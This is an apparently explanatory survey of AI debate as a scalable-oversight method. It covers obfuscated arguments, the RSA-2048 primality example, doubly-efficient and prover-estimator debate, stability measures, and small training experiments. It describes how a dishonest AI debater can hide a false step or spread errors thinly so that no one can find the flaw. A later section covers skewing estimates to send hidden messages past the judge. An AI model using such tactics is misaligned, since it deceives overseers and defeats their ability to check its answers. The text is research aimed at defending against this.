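The last rule was necessary because simply counting wins rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The exaggerated figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. A suitable scoring rule makes up for this by heavily penalizing the exaggerated figure in the other 2% of cases.

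Stalling was an early form of exhaustion, since the debate could go on forever without reaching anything the judge understood. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that if debaters are penalized for continuing, one who knows where the mistake is can take a few penalties to reach it, then make up for them by winning. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps taking penalties and never finds a mistake. But the penalties work only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

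### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted farther. On the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

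This is an obfuscated argument, since neither side can find the false step even though both know there is one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could build one for every physics question they had been studying. Their method is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer to be defended, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
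3. Check that the claim would really support the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of those two statements in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this hides the mistake so well. Alice wants to prove *F*, which is false. She picks a statement *A* that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true. She then claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Bob knows this, but he can only guess which claim to attack.

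Whichever claim Bob picks, Alice defends it by splitting it in two with another uncertain statement. After two rounds, the full argument has four final claims, and each is equally likely to be the one false claim. After ten rounds, it has 1,024. But the debate follows only one branch, so Alice writes only two claims per round, or 20 in all. Bob reaches the false claim only if he guesses right ten times in a row. In general, if *n* final claims look equally suspicious, his chance of picking the false one is 1/*n*.

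Making Bob a copy of Alice, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't help. He would know the same things as Alice, and she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

Alice can also hide a mistake by spreading it thinly. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob needed the true count for each half of the range. Suppose instead both debaters know the exact total but can only estimate the counts for large parts of the range. Barnes and colleagues show how Alice can exploit this. If she overstates the total by eight, she adds about four to her estimate for each half. Bob can't tell that either estimate is wrong, so he picks a half at random and she splits it again. The excess in the part they are discussing falls to about four, then two, then one, and after that most of the parts Bob could choose contain no error. With 13 halvings, his chance of ending on an error is about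 one in a thousand.

### The factoring example

The clearest example of an obfuscated argument involves prime numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime.

Bob can quickly show that she is wrong without finding a factor. If an odd number *N* is prime, dividing 2 to the power *N* − 1 by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. An ordinary computer can run the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this check, in a fraction of a second, even on a 617-digit number.

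*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice replies by dividing the possible factors into intervals and claiming that each contains no factor. She needs to cover only the numbers up to the square root of *N*, because one of the two primes must lie below it. Exactly one of her claims is therefore false. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that she is lying somewhere.

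To attack the right claim, Bob has to know which interval contains the prime. If he could always tell, he could factor the number by picking the right interval out of ten, dividing it into ten more and repeating this about 300 times. So refuting Alice reliably is as hard as factoring RSA-2048. If he guesses among ten equally suspicious intervals in each of six rounds, his chance of choosing correctly every time is one in a million.

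This is exhaustion in an extreme form. Alice needs only a few lines per round to lie, but Bob has to find a factor to refute her. With every published method for ordinary computers, the work of factoring grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, and a number this long would take far more computation than anyone could realistically use. (Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist.) In the notation of the cost inequality, *a* is tiny and *r* is enormous, so the resource ratio is practically zero. The cigarette companies had to outspend their opponents, but Alice could win even if Bob had a million times her resources. With unlimited computation, Bob would find the factor and the judge would rule for him, so he loses because he lacks computation, not because Alice is more persuasive.

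Barnes and Christiano offer this example only as a simple illustration and don't expect it to defeat a real debate. Bob's proof that the primality test works is fairly short, and he could probably convince a judge that checking it is much easier than finding a factor. If Alice can't point to an error in his proof, it is probably sound, but Bob's failure to find the false interval doesn't show that her argument is sound. The physics arguments worried them more because the honest and dishonest versions looked alike.

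### Why simple repairs fail

Any repair has to let the judge reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting correct ones. Suppose all 1,000 steps of an argument are correct, but a dishonest opponent says that it contains a mistake he can't find. The judge checks 50 random steps and finds nothing wrong. If the argument were obfuscated and had one false step, the same check would still find nothing wrong 95% of the time, so it would rarely help the judge tell the two arguments apart.

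Rejecting long arguments would defeat many lies, but also true claims that need a long defense. In one honest physics argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, about 30 claims covered less than half of the full case. An expert may know the answer by instinct but have to justify it to a layperson in many small steps. For the same reason, the judge can't simply reject arguments that differ from how the debater reached the answer.

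Some true claims have no usable argument. Barnes gives the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that it worked on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on. But the model no longer has access to the individual examples, so it can't tell which claim to defend or attack.

Penalizing the side that can't find a flaw would hurt an honest Bob, because he can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The existing penalty for choosing the next topic already hurts him, since he incurs it round after round without reaching a mistake. If Alice instead lost whenever Bob said that her argument contained a flaw he couldn't find, a dishonest Bob could beat every long true argument by saying so.

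Allowing more turns takes the debate further down a branch that Bob chose by guessing. If he guessed wrong early on, nothing he finds further down will help. He could go back and check the other branches, but Alice can make the argument grow faster than he can search it. In the logic example, ten more rounds require only 20 more claims from her but multiply the number of final claims by 1,024.

One possible fix is for each debater to write out a complete argument before the debate starts, and for a model trained to imitate a human judge to check every step. Barnes and Christiano accept that this works if the argument is short enough. But it gives up their earlier hope that debaters could justify an enormous argument by exploring a small part of it. Debaters could then settle only questions whose full justification is short enough to write out and check.

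*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a more ambitious fix, which is to test Alice on a question whose answer Bob already knows. Bob secretly multiplies two primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If she says that none of the intervals contains a factor, he reveals the primes, which shows that she makes such claims without knowing whether they are true. The test works only if she can't distinguish his number from the one in the debate.

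For some problems, Bob can't make up such a question. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into an unpredictable string of digits. Finding an input whose output has a special form, such as a long run of zeros, can take an enormous number of attempts. Bob can't plant a solution in advance, because he would have to solve the same hard problem to find one. Alice could also escape the test by answering "I don't know". To count that against her, Bob would need to show that his question was about as hard as the original, and Irving acknowledged that he and his colleagues didn't know how to define this usefully.

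### When honest arguments might be recognizable

A judge can learn something from Bob's failure to find a flaw if a flaw in that kind of argument would normally be easy to find. The honest side could try to start a separate debate about whether it would be. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument suspicious because reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. But this kind of feeling comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. She said that in quantum physics she would have no idea which arguments were reasonable.

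Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if random checks would probably expose a flaw. This holds if the argument is short or stable, meaning that a few errors would not overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

The experiments don't show how common this problem is. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this in general. The researchers had built a number of these arguments and judged for themselves that the flaws were hard to find, but they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws. The honest debaters might also have won with better arguments of their own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI debaters are likely to drift toward obfuscation in some settings because it arose naturally in these experiments.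 The concern is reasonable, but the experiments are weak evidence for it because they involved people arguing about a few physics problems.

Even so, later safety plans take the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among its key assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that debate can't work unless an honest debater can efficiently answer arguments made in bad faith.

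In comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Barnes suggested, more hopefully, that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct in most subjects. Such an argument has to spread a small chance of error over many claims. That is easy with intervals of numbers, but in most subjects a liar who makes many detailed claims would probably soon contradict herself. If researchers could identify the conditions that make obfuscation possible, judges could trust arguments wherever those conditions were absent.

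Irving replied that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. For instance, someone asked for the best option may offer the best one found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. He thought Bob could win in most such cases with a larger budget, so the judge could rerun the debate with extra resources for each side in turn and see whether the answer changed. This wouldn't work for factoring, because searching a thousand times as many numbers would still almost certainly find nothing. Irving hopes that such wide gaps appear only in problems with some special structure, which the debate's rules could then exploit.

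## Doubly-efficient debate, which limits the honest side's computation

One fix for obfuscated arguments is to make Alice write out her complete argument at the start, so that Bob can go through it until he finds the false step.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras at Google DeepMind designed doubly-efficient debate, a game built around this rule. They posted it in 2023 and published it in 2024. They prove that the honest side can win with little more computation than it would need to solve the problem alone, however much computation its opponent has.

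### The formal guarantee

Alice and Bob debate a yes-or-no question. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and either may be the honest one. The question comes with a procedure that answers it in at most *T* steps. Some steps consult human judgment, which the theory treats as an oracle. Only the judge puts questions to real people. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, and they may lie about their predictions.

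A protocol consists of an honest strategy for each debater and rules for the judge. It has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes and Alice plays honestly, the judge accepts her claim with a probability of at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts her claim with a probability of at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

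Here *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. The definition also limits the running times of the honest debater and the judge, and the number of questions the judge asks people. It sets no limit on the dishonest debater.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge are both efficient. The honest debater must finish in polynomial time, and the judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the input and of each question to people. Ideally, the judge asks the same small number of questions however long the procedure is. The 2018 theory limited only the judge's time.

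### One wrong step

The simplest protocol assumes that people agree, so that every question to them has one fixed answer. Suppose the procedure is to collect 500 studies on caffeine and learning, discard any with a clear methodological flaw, and average the results of the rest. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step, including her 500 verdicts on flaws.
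2. Bob carries it out too, compares his results with hers, and names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the earlier results it relies on. If it is correct, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Bob names the verdict on study 212, the judge asks people about study 212 and ignores the other 499. The average also has to be calculated in small steps, such as adding one number to a running total, so that no step takes long to check.

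If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow correctly from the ones before it, and Bob can find that step by doing the work himself. If Alice is honest, every step is correct, and she wins whichever one Bob names.

This rule prevents the trick in the factoring example. To claim that an interval contains no factor, Alice has to write out the division by every number in it, which would take far more steps than anyone could perform.

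The honest debater's computation is at most proportional to *T* log *T*, where the logarithm appears because keeping track of one's place in a computation of *T* steps takes about log *T* binary digits. A million steps requires about 20 digits, so the honest side needs roughly 20 million basic operations. This limit depends on the task and stays the same however much money the dishonest side spends.

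Lying can still take less computation than checking. Alice has to write all *T* steps, but she can write a verdict without thinking about the study, while Bob has to consider it properly. The guarantee also covers only one debate at a time, so an attacker who could start 1,000 debates over false claims would multiply Bob's work by 1,000. This needn't happen in training, because the developer chooses the questions.

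The developer also has to run both debaters. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate continues after training without human judges, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection. Bob has to repeat Alice's computation to know whether to object, so every answer takes roughly twice as much computation.

### Cross-examination

The judge in this protocol can look up one step without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this lookup in their definition of cross-examination, which also lets the judge and the debaters question separate copies of either debater. The copies can't communicate, so a liar's copies have to give consistent answers without knowing what the others have said. With language models, the designers can create a copy by running the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

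Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination in their physics debates to deal with ambiguous words. In one debate, about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, which it doesn't. The dishonest debater switched between these two meanings of "displacement" depending on which part of the argument was being challenged.

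Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the opponent, made before the attack, which meaning it intended. Either answer exposes a mistake. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed an approximation with teams of two. One partner leaves the room, returns, sees only the earlier part of the debate, and answers the same question. They had not tested this version.

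In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. That result assumes both debaters have unlimited computation, so it doesn't show that the honest side can avoid exhausting its resources. Doubly-efficient debate uses cross-examination on a much smaller class of problems, for which the honest side has enough computation to take part.

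Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination. Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the procedure, and Bob says whether the error lies in the first or second half. They then repeat this with the half he picks. For a procedure with a million steps, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

Bob can always tell which half is wrong by running the computation himself. He runs about a million steps in the first round, half a million in the second, and so on, for a total of about two million. In the prime-counting debate, which used the same halving, he needed about a million billion steps. He needs far fewer here because doubly-efficient debate accepts only procedures that the debaters have enough compute to run in full.

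The judge has to read more in the halving version, because Alice states the whole contents of the memory in every round. If the memory holds 10,000 symbols, the judge has to read about 200,000. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the disputed step and what it relies on.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed. For such questions, the protocol treats human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each question has a probability of yes instead of a fixed answer. Each step now has four parts:

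1. Alice states the probability that the result is yes, given the results so far. Suppose she says there is a 75% chance that a person would call the study flawed.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a fresh copy of Alice. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, she records a yes. Here 0.3 is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed.
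4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes her probability.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last result Alice records is the verdict.

Both sides supply random numbers to prevent cheating. If either side's number is truly random and independent of the other's, the result is random too, and a dishonest debater can't influence it.

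Small errors are harder to handle. If Alice slightly misstates the probability at each of a million steps, Bob may not be able to prove any single misstatement, but together the errors could change the verdict. The theorem therefore applies only to procedures that aren't too sensitive to such errors, with sensitivity measured by a number *K*. If no judgment's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount.

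The share of a population that says yes has low sensitivity, since a few wrong answers barely affect it. Whether the number of yes answers is odd or even has very high sensitivity, because one wrong answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a question like the odd-or-even one is almost meaningless when fallible people supply the answers.

Under these rules the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and designers can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. I calculate, using the standard formula for repeated trials, that about 130 debates would give a 99% chance of the right verdict.

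 The honest side's burden grows 130-fold as well, but it still doesn't depend on what the opponent spends.

The table shows how resource use grows, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the amount of memory the procedure uses, and *l* is the length of the longest question put to people.

| Version | Honest debater's computation | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | a fixed number |
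| Full written procedure | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | a fixed number |
| Random judgments | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The constant factors matter a great deal in the last row. In the 2023 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the judge collects 192*d*² log 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. When *K* is 1, that comes to about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. The judge needs this many because it has to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's estimate. When *K* is 2, it needs about 80 million.

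The honest debater has to simulate even more answers. For a procedure of a million steps with *K* equal to 1, it simulates about 80 million for each judgment it estimates.

Asking real people at every step would take at most *T* answers, so with these constants the protocol saves human effort only if the procedure has more than 20 million steps. A practical version could probably work with far fewer answers, since researchers rarely optimize the constants in proofs like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, using somewhat different rules and constants.

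Because the judge tolerates small errors, a debater could use them to send the hidden messages that Holland, Zhu and Xue describe. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, it could skew its estimates slightly to hint that poor maintenance was to blame. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object to a slant that persists over many steps. This gives the judge more to check but doesn't increase the debaters' sampling work at each step.

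### What the honest side needs

The debaters have to predict human judgments very accurately. In the simplest protocol, a single mistake, even an honest one, loses the debate. If Alice makes an average of one mistake per million steps, she would complete a million-step procedure without a mistake only 37% of the time. She could check her work repeatedly, but that would require more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how accurate AI systems are, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

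The bound also leaves out the computation needed to find a solution. In one version of the game, Alice isn't given a procedure, so she has to propose a plan for answering the caffeine question, justify it and carry it out. The bound covers only the computation she needs once she has the plan and its justification. If she can't find them, she can't defend a true claim, however efficient the debate is. An honest Bob doesn't have this problem, because he only has to check what Alice proposes.

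A dishonest Alice could still propose the most laborious plan the rules allow. Bob is safe only if the designers set a maximum length and give him enough computation to check a plan of that length.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that the protocol also requires Alice to reveal her solution to both the opponent and the judge, which rules out privacy. That could matter to a company that wants to prove something about secret code.

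None of this corrects people's systematic mistakes. If most people wrongly consider a sound study flawed, the judge will rule against an honest debater who defends it. More computation wouldn't help the honest side, so this would be a loss by persuasion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such biases as a subject for future work when they presented the paper in 2024.

Finally, the theorem proves that a good honest strategy exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Training should encourage honesty because it improves a debater's chance of winning, but an imperfectly trained debater may still fail to notice the wrong step.

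### The price of writing everything down

The honest side's work is bounded because Alice has to write out the full argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how limiting this requirement is with the example of code review, in which one AI writes a large set of changes to a program and another looks for mistakes.

In a recursive debate, where each round examines one part of the previous claim, the review might go like this:

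1. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library (a collection of code that other people wrote).
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

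The judge only has to check which version is in use. Nobody has to explain the rest of the code.

In doubly-efficient debate, the coder has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice".

The difference grows quickly with the depth of the argument. Suppose every claim rests on ten others, and the argument goes ten levels deep. A recursive debate follows one path and needs about 100 claims, but the full argument has 10 billion claims at its lowest level. Writing those down at a thousand claims a second would take nearly four months.

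A dishonest opponent can't make this task any larger, but it may already be too large. In that case nobody can use the game to defend the claim, even if it is true. Some computations may also have no written form that people could follow, even though an AI can carry them out quickly.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists doubly-efficient debate among protocols that are all "insufficient in at least some way". Brown-Cohen and colleagues had themselves asked whether an honest side could stay efficient without a full written argument. Later recursive protocols make this possible for stable arguments.

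### The judge's burden is a separate question

A debate protocol can save the judge's time without saving the debaters' time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly. This definition doesn't limit the length of the debate or the debaters' computation.

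The 23 bits for a million logic steps come from a general formula. In a circuit, a network of *s* simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one, identifying the disputed gate takes log₂ *s* bits and checking it takes three, so the judge reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits. Alice has to write down the output of every gate, so each extra bit for the judge doubles her work.

| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Values Alice writes |
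|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 13 | about 1,000 |
| 2^20 | 23 | about 1 million |
| 2^40 | 43 | about 1 trillion |
| 2^100 | 103 | about 10^30 |

The judge could read the 103 bits in the last row in a minute or two, but no computer could write or check 10^30 values, so the theorem doesn't protect the honest side.

A judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, because with fewer, the places the judge might look wouldn't cover the whole input. Choosing some of the places at random would save at most a few bits.

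Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if a debate can decide a problem with a polynomial-time judge, it can do so with a judge who reads only a logarithmic amount. Alice writes out the computation the judge would have performed after reading the whole debate, and Bob points to a wrong step in it, so the debaters take over work the judge would otherwise do.

The paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited computation. Doubly-efficient debate resolves this for procedures that both debaters have enough computation to run, keeping both the honest side's computation and the judge's reading low. For harder problems, such as those in PSPACE that would take exponential time to solve, the theorem limits only how much the judge has to read.

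## Debate on stable arguments, where nobody has to find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate protects the honest side only if Alice can write out her whole argument. Two later protocols let her defend one branch at a time, as in the original game. Neither side can find the false step in an obfuscated argument, so these protocols don't require Bob to find it. In the first, prover-estimator debate, Bob only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In the second, he picks parts at random for checking.

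An honest Alice can count on winning under either protocol only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims rarely overturn the conclusion.

### Measuring stability

Li and colleagues illustrate stability with the AI agent that writes a social science paper. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption in the paper is justified because most published studies support it. For each of the 99 studies, she says whether it is correct and supports the assumption, and she counts 66 that do, or two thirds.

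Fifty studies make a majority, so if the assumption is unjustified, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. A claim picked at random from the 66 then has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of being false. The measure of stability, ρ (rho), is the inverse of this minimum chance, which here is 66/17, or 3.9. For a large number of studies with two thirds in favor, ρ is 4, because false claims must make up at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the two thirds in favor.

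If Alice counts only 50 studies in favor, a single false claim overturns the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, and ρ is 50. A conclusion that needs all 99 claims to be true is even more fragile.

| What Alice says about 99 supporting claims | False claims needed to overturn the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 |
| 80 are true, and a majority is enough | 31 | 2.6 |
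| 66 are true, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 |
| 60 are true, and a majority is enough | 11 | 5.5 |
| 50 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 |
| 99 are true, and all of them must be | 1 | 99 |

The same number, ρ, also limits how far small errors about the parts can add up, because the error about the conclusion is at most ρ times the largest error about any part. Suppose all of Alice's claims are true and Bob wants to deny her conclusion while being as little wrong as possible about any single study. He can say that 17 of the 66 studies, chosen at random, are bad. He is then off by 26 percentage points about each study and by 100 points about the conclusion, which is 3.9 times as much. If the conclusion instead requires all of 99 claims to be true, he can say that one of them, chosen at random, is false, which makes him off by only one point about each.

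### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published prover-estimator debate in June 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in its main theorem. In the corrected version, Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
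3. She splits the claim into supporting claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them. He can link these, for instance by saying that exactly one of the claims is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each supporting claim true or false. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, turns these marks into a verdict on the claim above.
5. Alice gains points if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. Bob loses whatever she gains.
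6. Alice picks one of the supporting claims, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 5 for that claim.
7. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and this decision replaces the random draw.

The levels count down from *d* at the top to 0 at the bottom. If Bob's earlier probability was *p* and the verdict is *v* (1 for true, 0 for false), Alice's gain at level *k* is

*a*(*v* − *p*)/ρ^*k*,

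where *a* is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Each round therefore counts ρ times as much as the one before. Alice also gets an opening payment of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a true claim with three levels of argument, and ρ is 4. An honest Bob gives the claim a probability of 100%, so Alice collects the opening payment of 1/256 and has nothing to correct. If Bob is dishonest and says 0%, she loses that payment. He can then tell the truth about the supporting claims, contradicting his answer about the main one, or keep lying. Because the argument is stable, he can reduce his error by at most a factor of four with each level, and Alice always picks the claim he is most wrong about.

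| Level | Bob's smallest possible error about the claim | Points per unit of error | Alice's gain if Bob stops lying here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 0 (judge) | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

Bob's lie saves him 1/256 at the start, but he loses at least 1/64 later, whenever he gives it up. The completeness guarantee is that if the argument is stable and Alice knows the right answer to every supporting claim, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points, however much computation Bob has.

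The 2025 version was stricter. It required that small errors about the supporting claims produce an error at most half as large about the conclusion. But Bob can link his errors. If he says there is a 1% chance that all the supporting claims are false together, he is off by one percentage point about each of them and by one percentage point about the conclusion. No argument can shrink errors linked this way. The July version allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level and sets the rewards to match.

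### Why an obfuscated lie earns nothing

In the factoring example, Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime and that none of ten intervals contains a factor. Bob runs the quick primality test and gives her main claim a probability of zero. He no longer has to pick the right interval, and can instead say that exactly one of the ten contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each.

To gain points, Alice has to pick an interval and say which way Bob is wrong about it. Suppose she says the fourth interval is empty and his 90% is too low. Over many numbers of this kind, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but the tenth time she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

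0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting in the other direction also averages zero. She can't do better, because she knows nothing about where the factor is.

The general soundness guarantee covers an average over many questions. Whatever Alice does, some Bob of limited size can keep her average score below

*s*/ρ^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *s* is the share of questions that she answers correctly and *η* is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an Alice who is always right and has stable arguments can get 1/256. One who is right 80% of the time gets at most 0.8/256 plus the margin, so training her to maximize her score should push her towards the truth.

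Developers can also use Alice's score to check whether training has worked, but only if Bob is this good. For example, if the margin is 5% of 1/256 and Alice averages 95% of 1/256, she must be answering at least 90% of the questions correctly.

Only an honest Alice needs a stable argument. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing even if she splits her claim in the most fragile way she can, into questions that nobody can answer.

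### How much computation the estimator needs

In the factoring example, Bob knows that the main claim is false. Often he won't know this, and he doesn't need to. He needs probability estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. This means that no simple test built from her own answers would reveal a difference, on average over the questions, between his estimates and the right answers.

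Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by starting with bad ones and correcting them. If Alice splits her claim into *q* parts, Bob first treats all 2^*q* combinations of true and false as equally likely. Whenever Alice could exploit his estimates, he shifts them slightly to remove her advantage. Each correction makes measurable progress, so a limited number is enough. The finished Bob applies these corrections in sequence, consulting a copy of Alice for each one.

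His computation is therefore a multiple of hers, and the multiple doesn't depend on how hard the false step is to find. That is why the protocol removes the extreme form of exhaustion in the factoring example. Apart from constant factors, the multiple is at most

*q* 2^(3*q*) *nd*²/*η*²,

where *n* is the length of the question in bits.

This grows exponentially with the number of parts, because Bob has to track every combination. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three parts, 134 million for nine parts and more than 10^89 for 99 parts, so Bob could never use this method on all 99 studies at once. The protocol is meant for arguments with a small, fixed number of parts at each level.

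Even then the bound can be enormous. With nine parts, six of them true, majority rule gives a ρ of 3. For three levels, a question of 1,000 bits and a margin of a tenth of the honest score, the formula gives about 7 × 10^18. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained network might find good probabilities with far less work. The theorem shows that Bob's work doesn't explode when the questions get longer or the flaw gets harder to find, but on its own it doesn't show that an honest Bob could do the amount of work required.

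Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same set of skills, as if they were copies of one model, and that the protection fails if they don't.

### Whether training would find this estimator

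Nobody can run the correction procedure in the proof, because each step compares Bob's estimates with the right answers, and finding those would take exponential computation. The proof shows only that a fairly small Bob exists, and training may not find him. He is also a response to one particular Alice, so a change in her strategy may require a different Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

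Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as both debaters. The models debated reading comprehension questions about long passages, and a stronger commercial model judged. After training, Bob's estimates were still unreliable. In a sample debate, his estimates stayed close to 50% at every level, even though he could see the passage. Alice's average score stayed near or below zero, and she often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it.

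Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards in the theory don't translate well into what models learn. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because models this small struggled with the reading. Training the largest one for 120 rounds took four days on their hardware. They kept the debates shallow and never tested an obfuscated argument, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol protects an honest side from exhaustion.

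*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general, theoretical reason for caution. It studies debaters who must learn from verdicts how the judge decides. It constructs problems that opposing debaters can never learn but cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. It also shows that in some problems, each wrong verdict causes the debaters to make ten mistakes, or even a hundred.

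### Sampling the argument instead of judging it

In October 2026 Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol that requires much less of Bob. He only has to understand how the supporting claims combine, and doesn't need to estimate anything or understand the subject.

1. Alice answers the question, splits her answer into supporting claims and says which of them are true. If these don't lead to her answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
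2. Bob calculates ρ for this step of the argument. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. If it is within the limit, Bob picks one supporting claim at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the same way.
4. At the bottom, the judge checks the one claim that remains. Alice wins if she was right about it.

With a limit of 4, Alice may base a conclusion on 66 studies out of 99. If she bases it on 65, ρ is 65/16, or about 4.06, which exceeds the limit, so she loses immediately.

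Bob should sometimes be more likely to pick some claims than others. To set the probabilities, he finds every set of supporting claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. He then gives each claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while keeping the sum in every such set at least 1. That total is ρ, and Bob picks each claim with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ.

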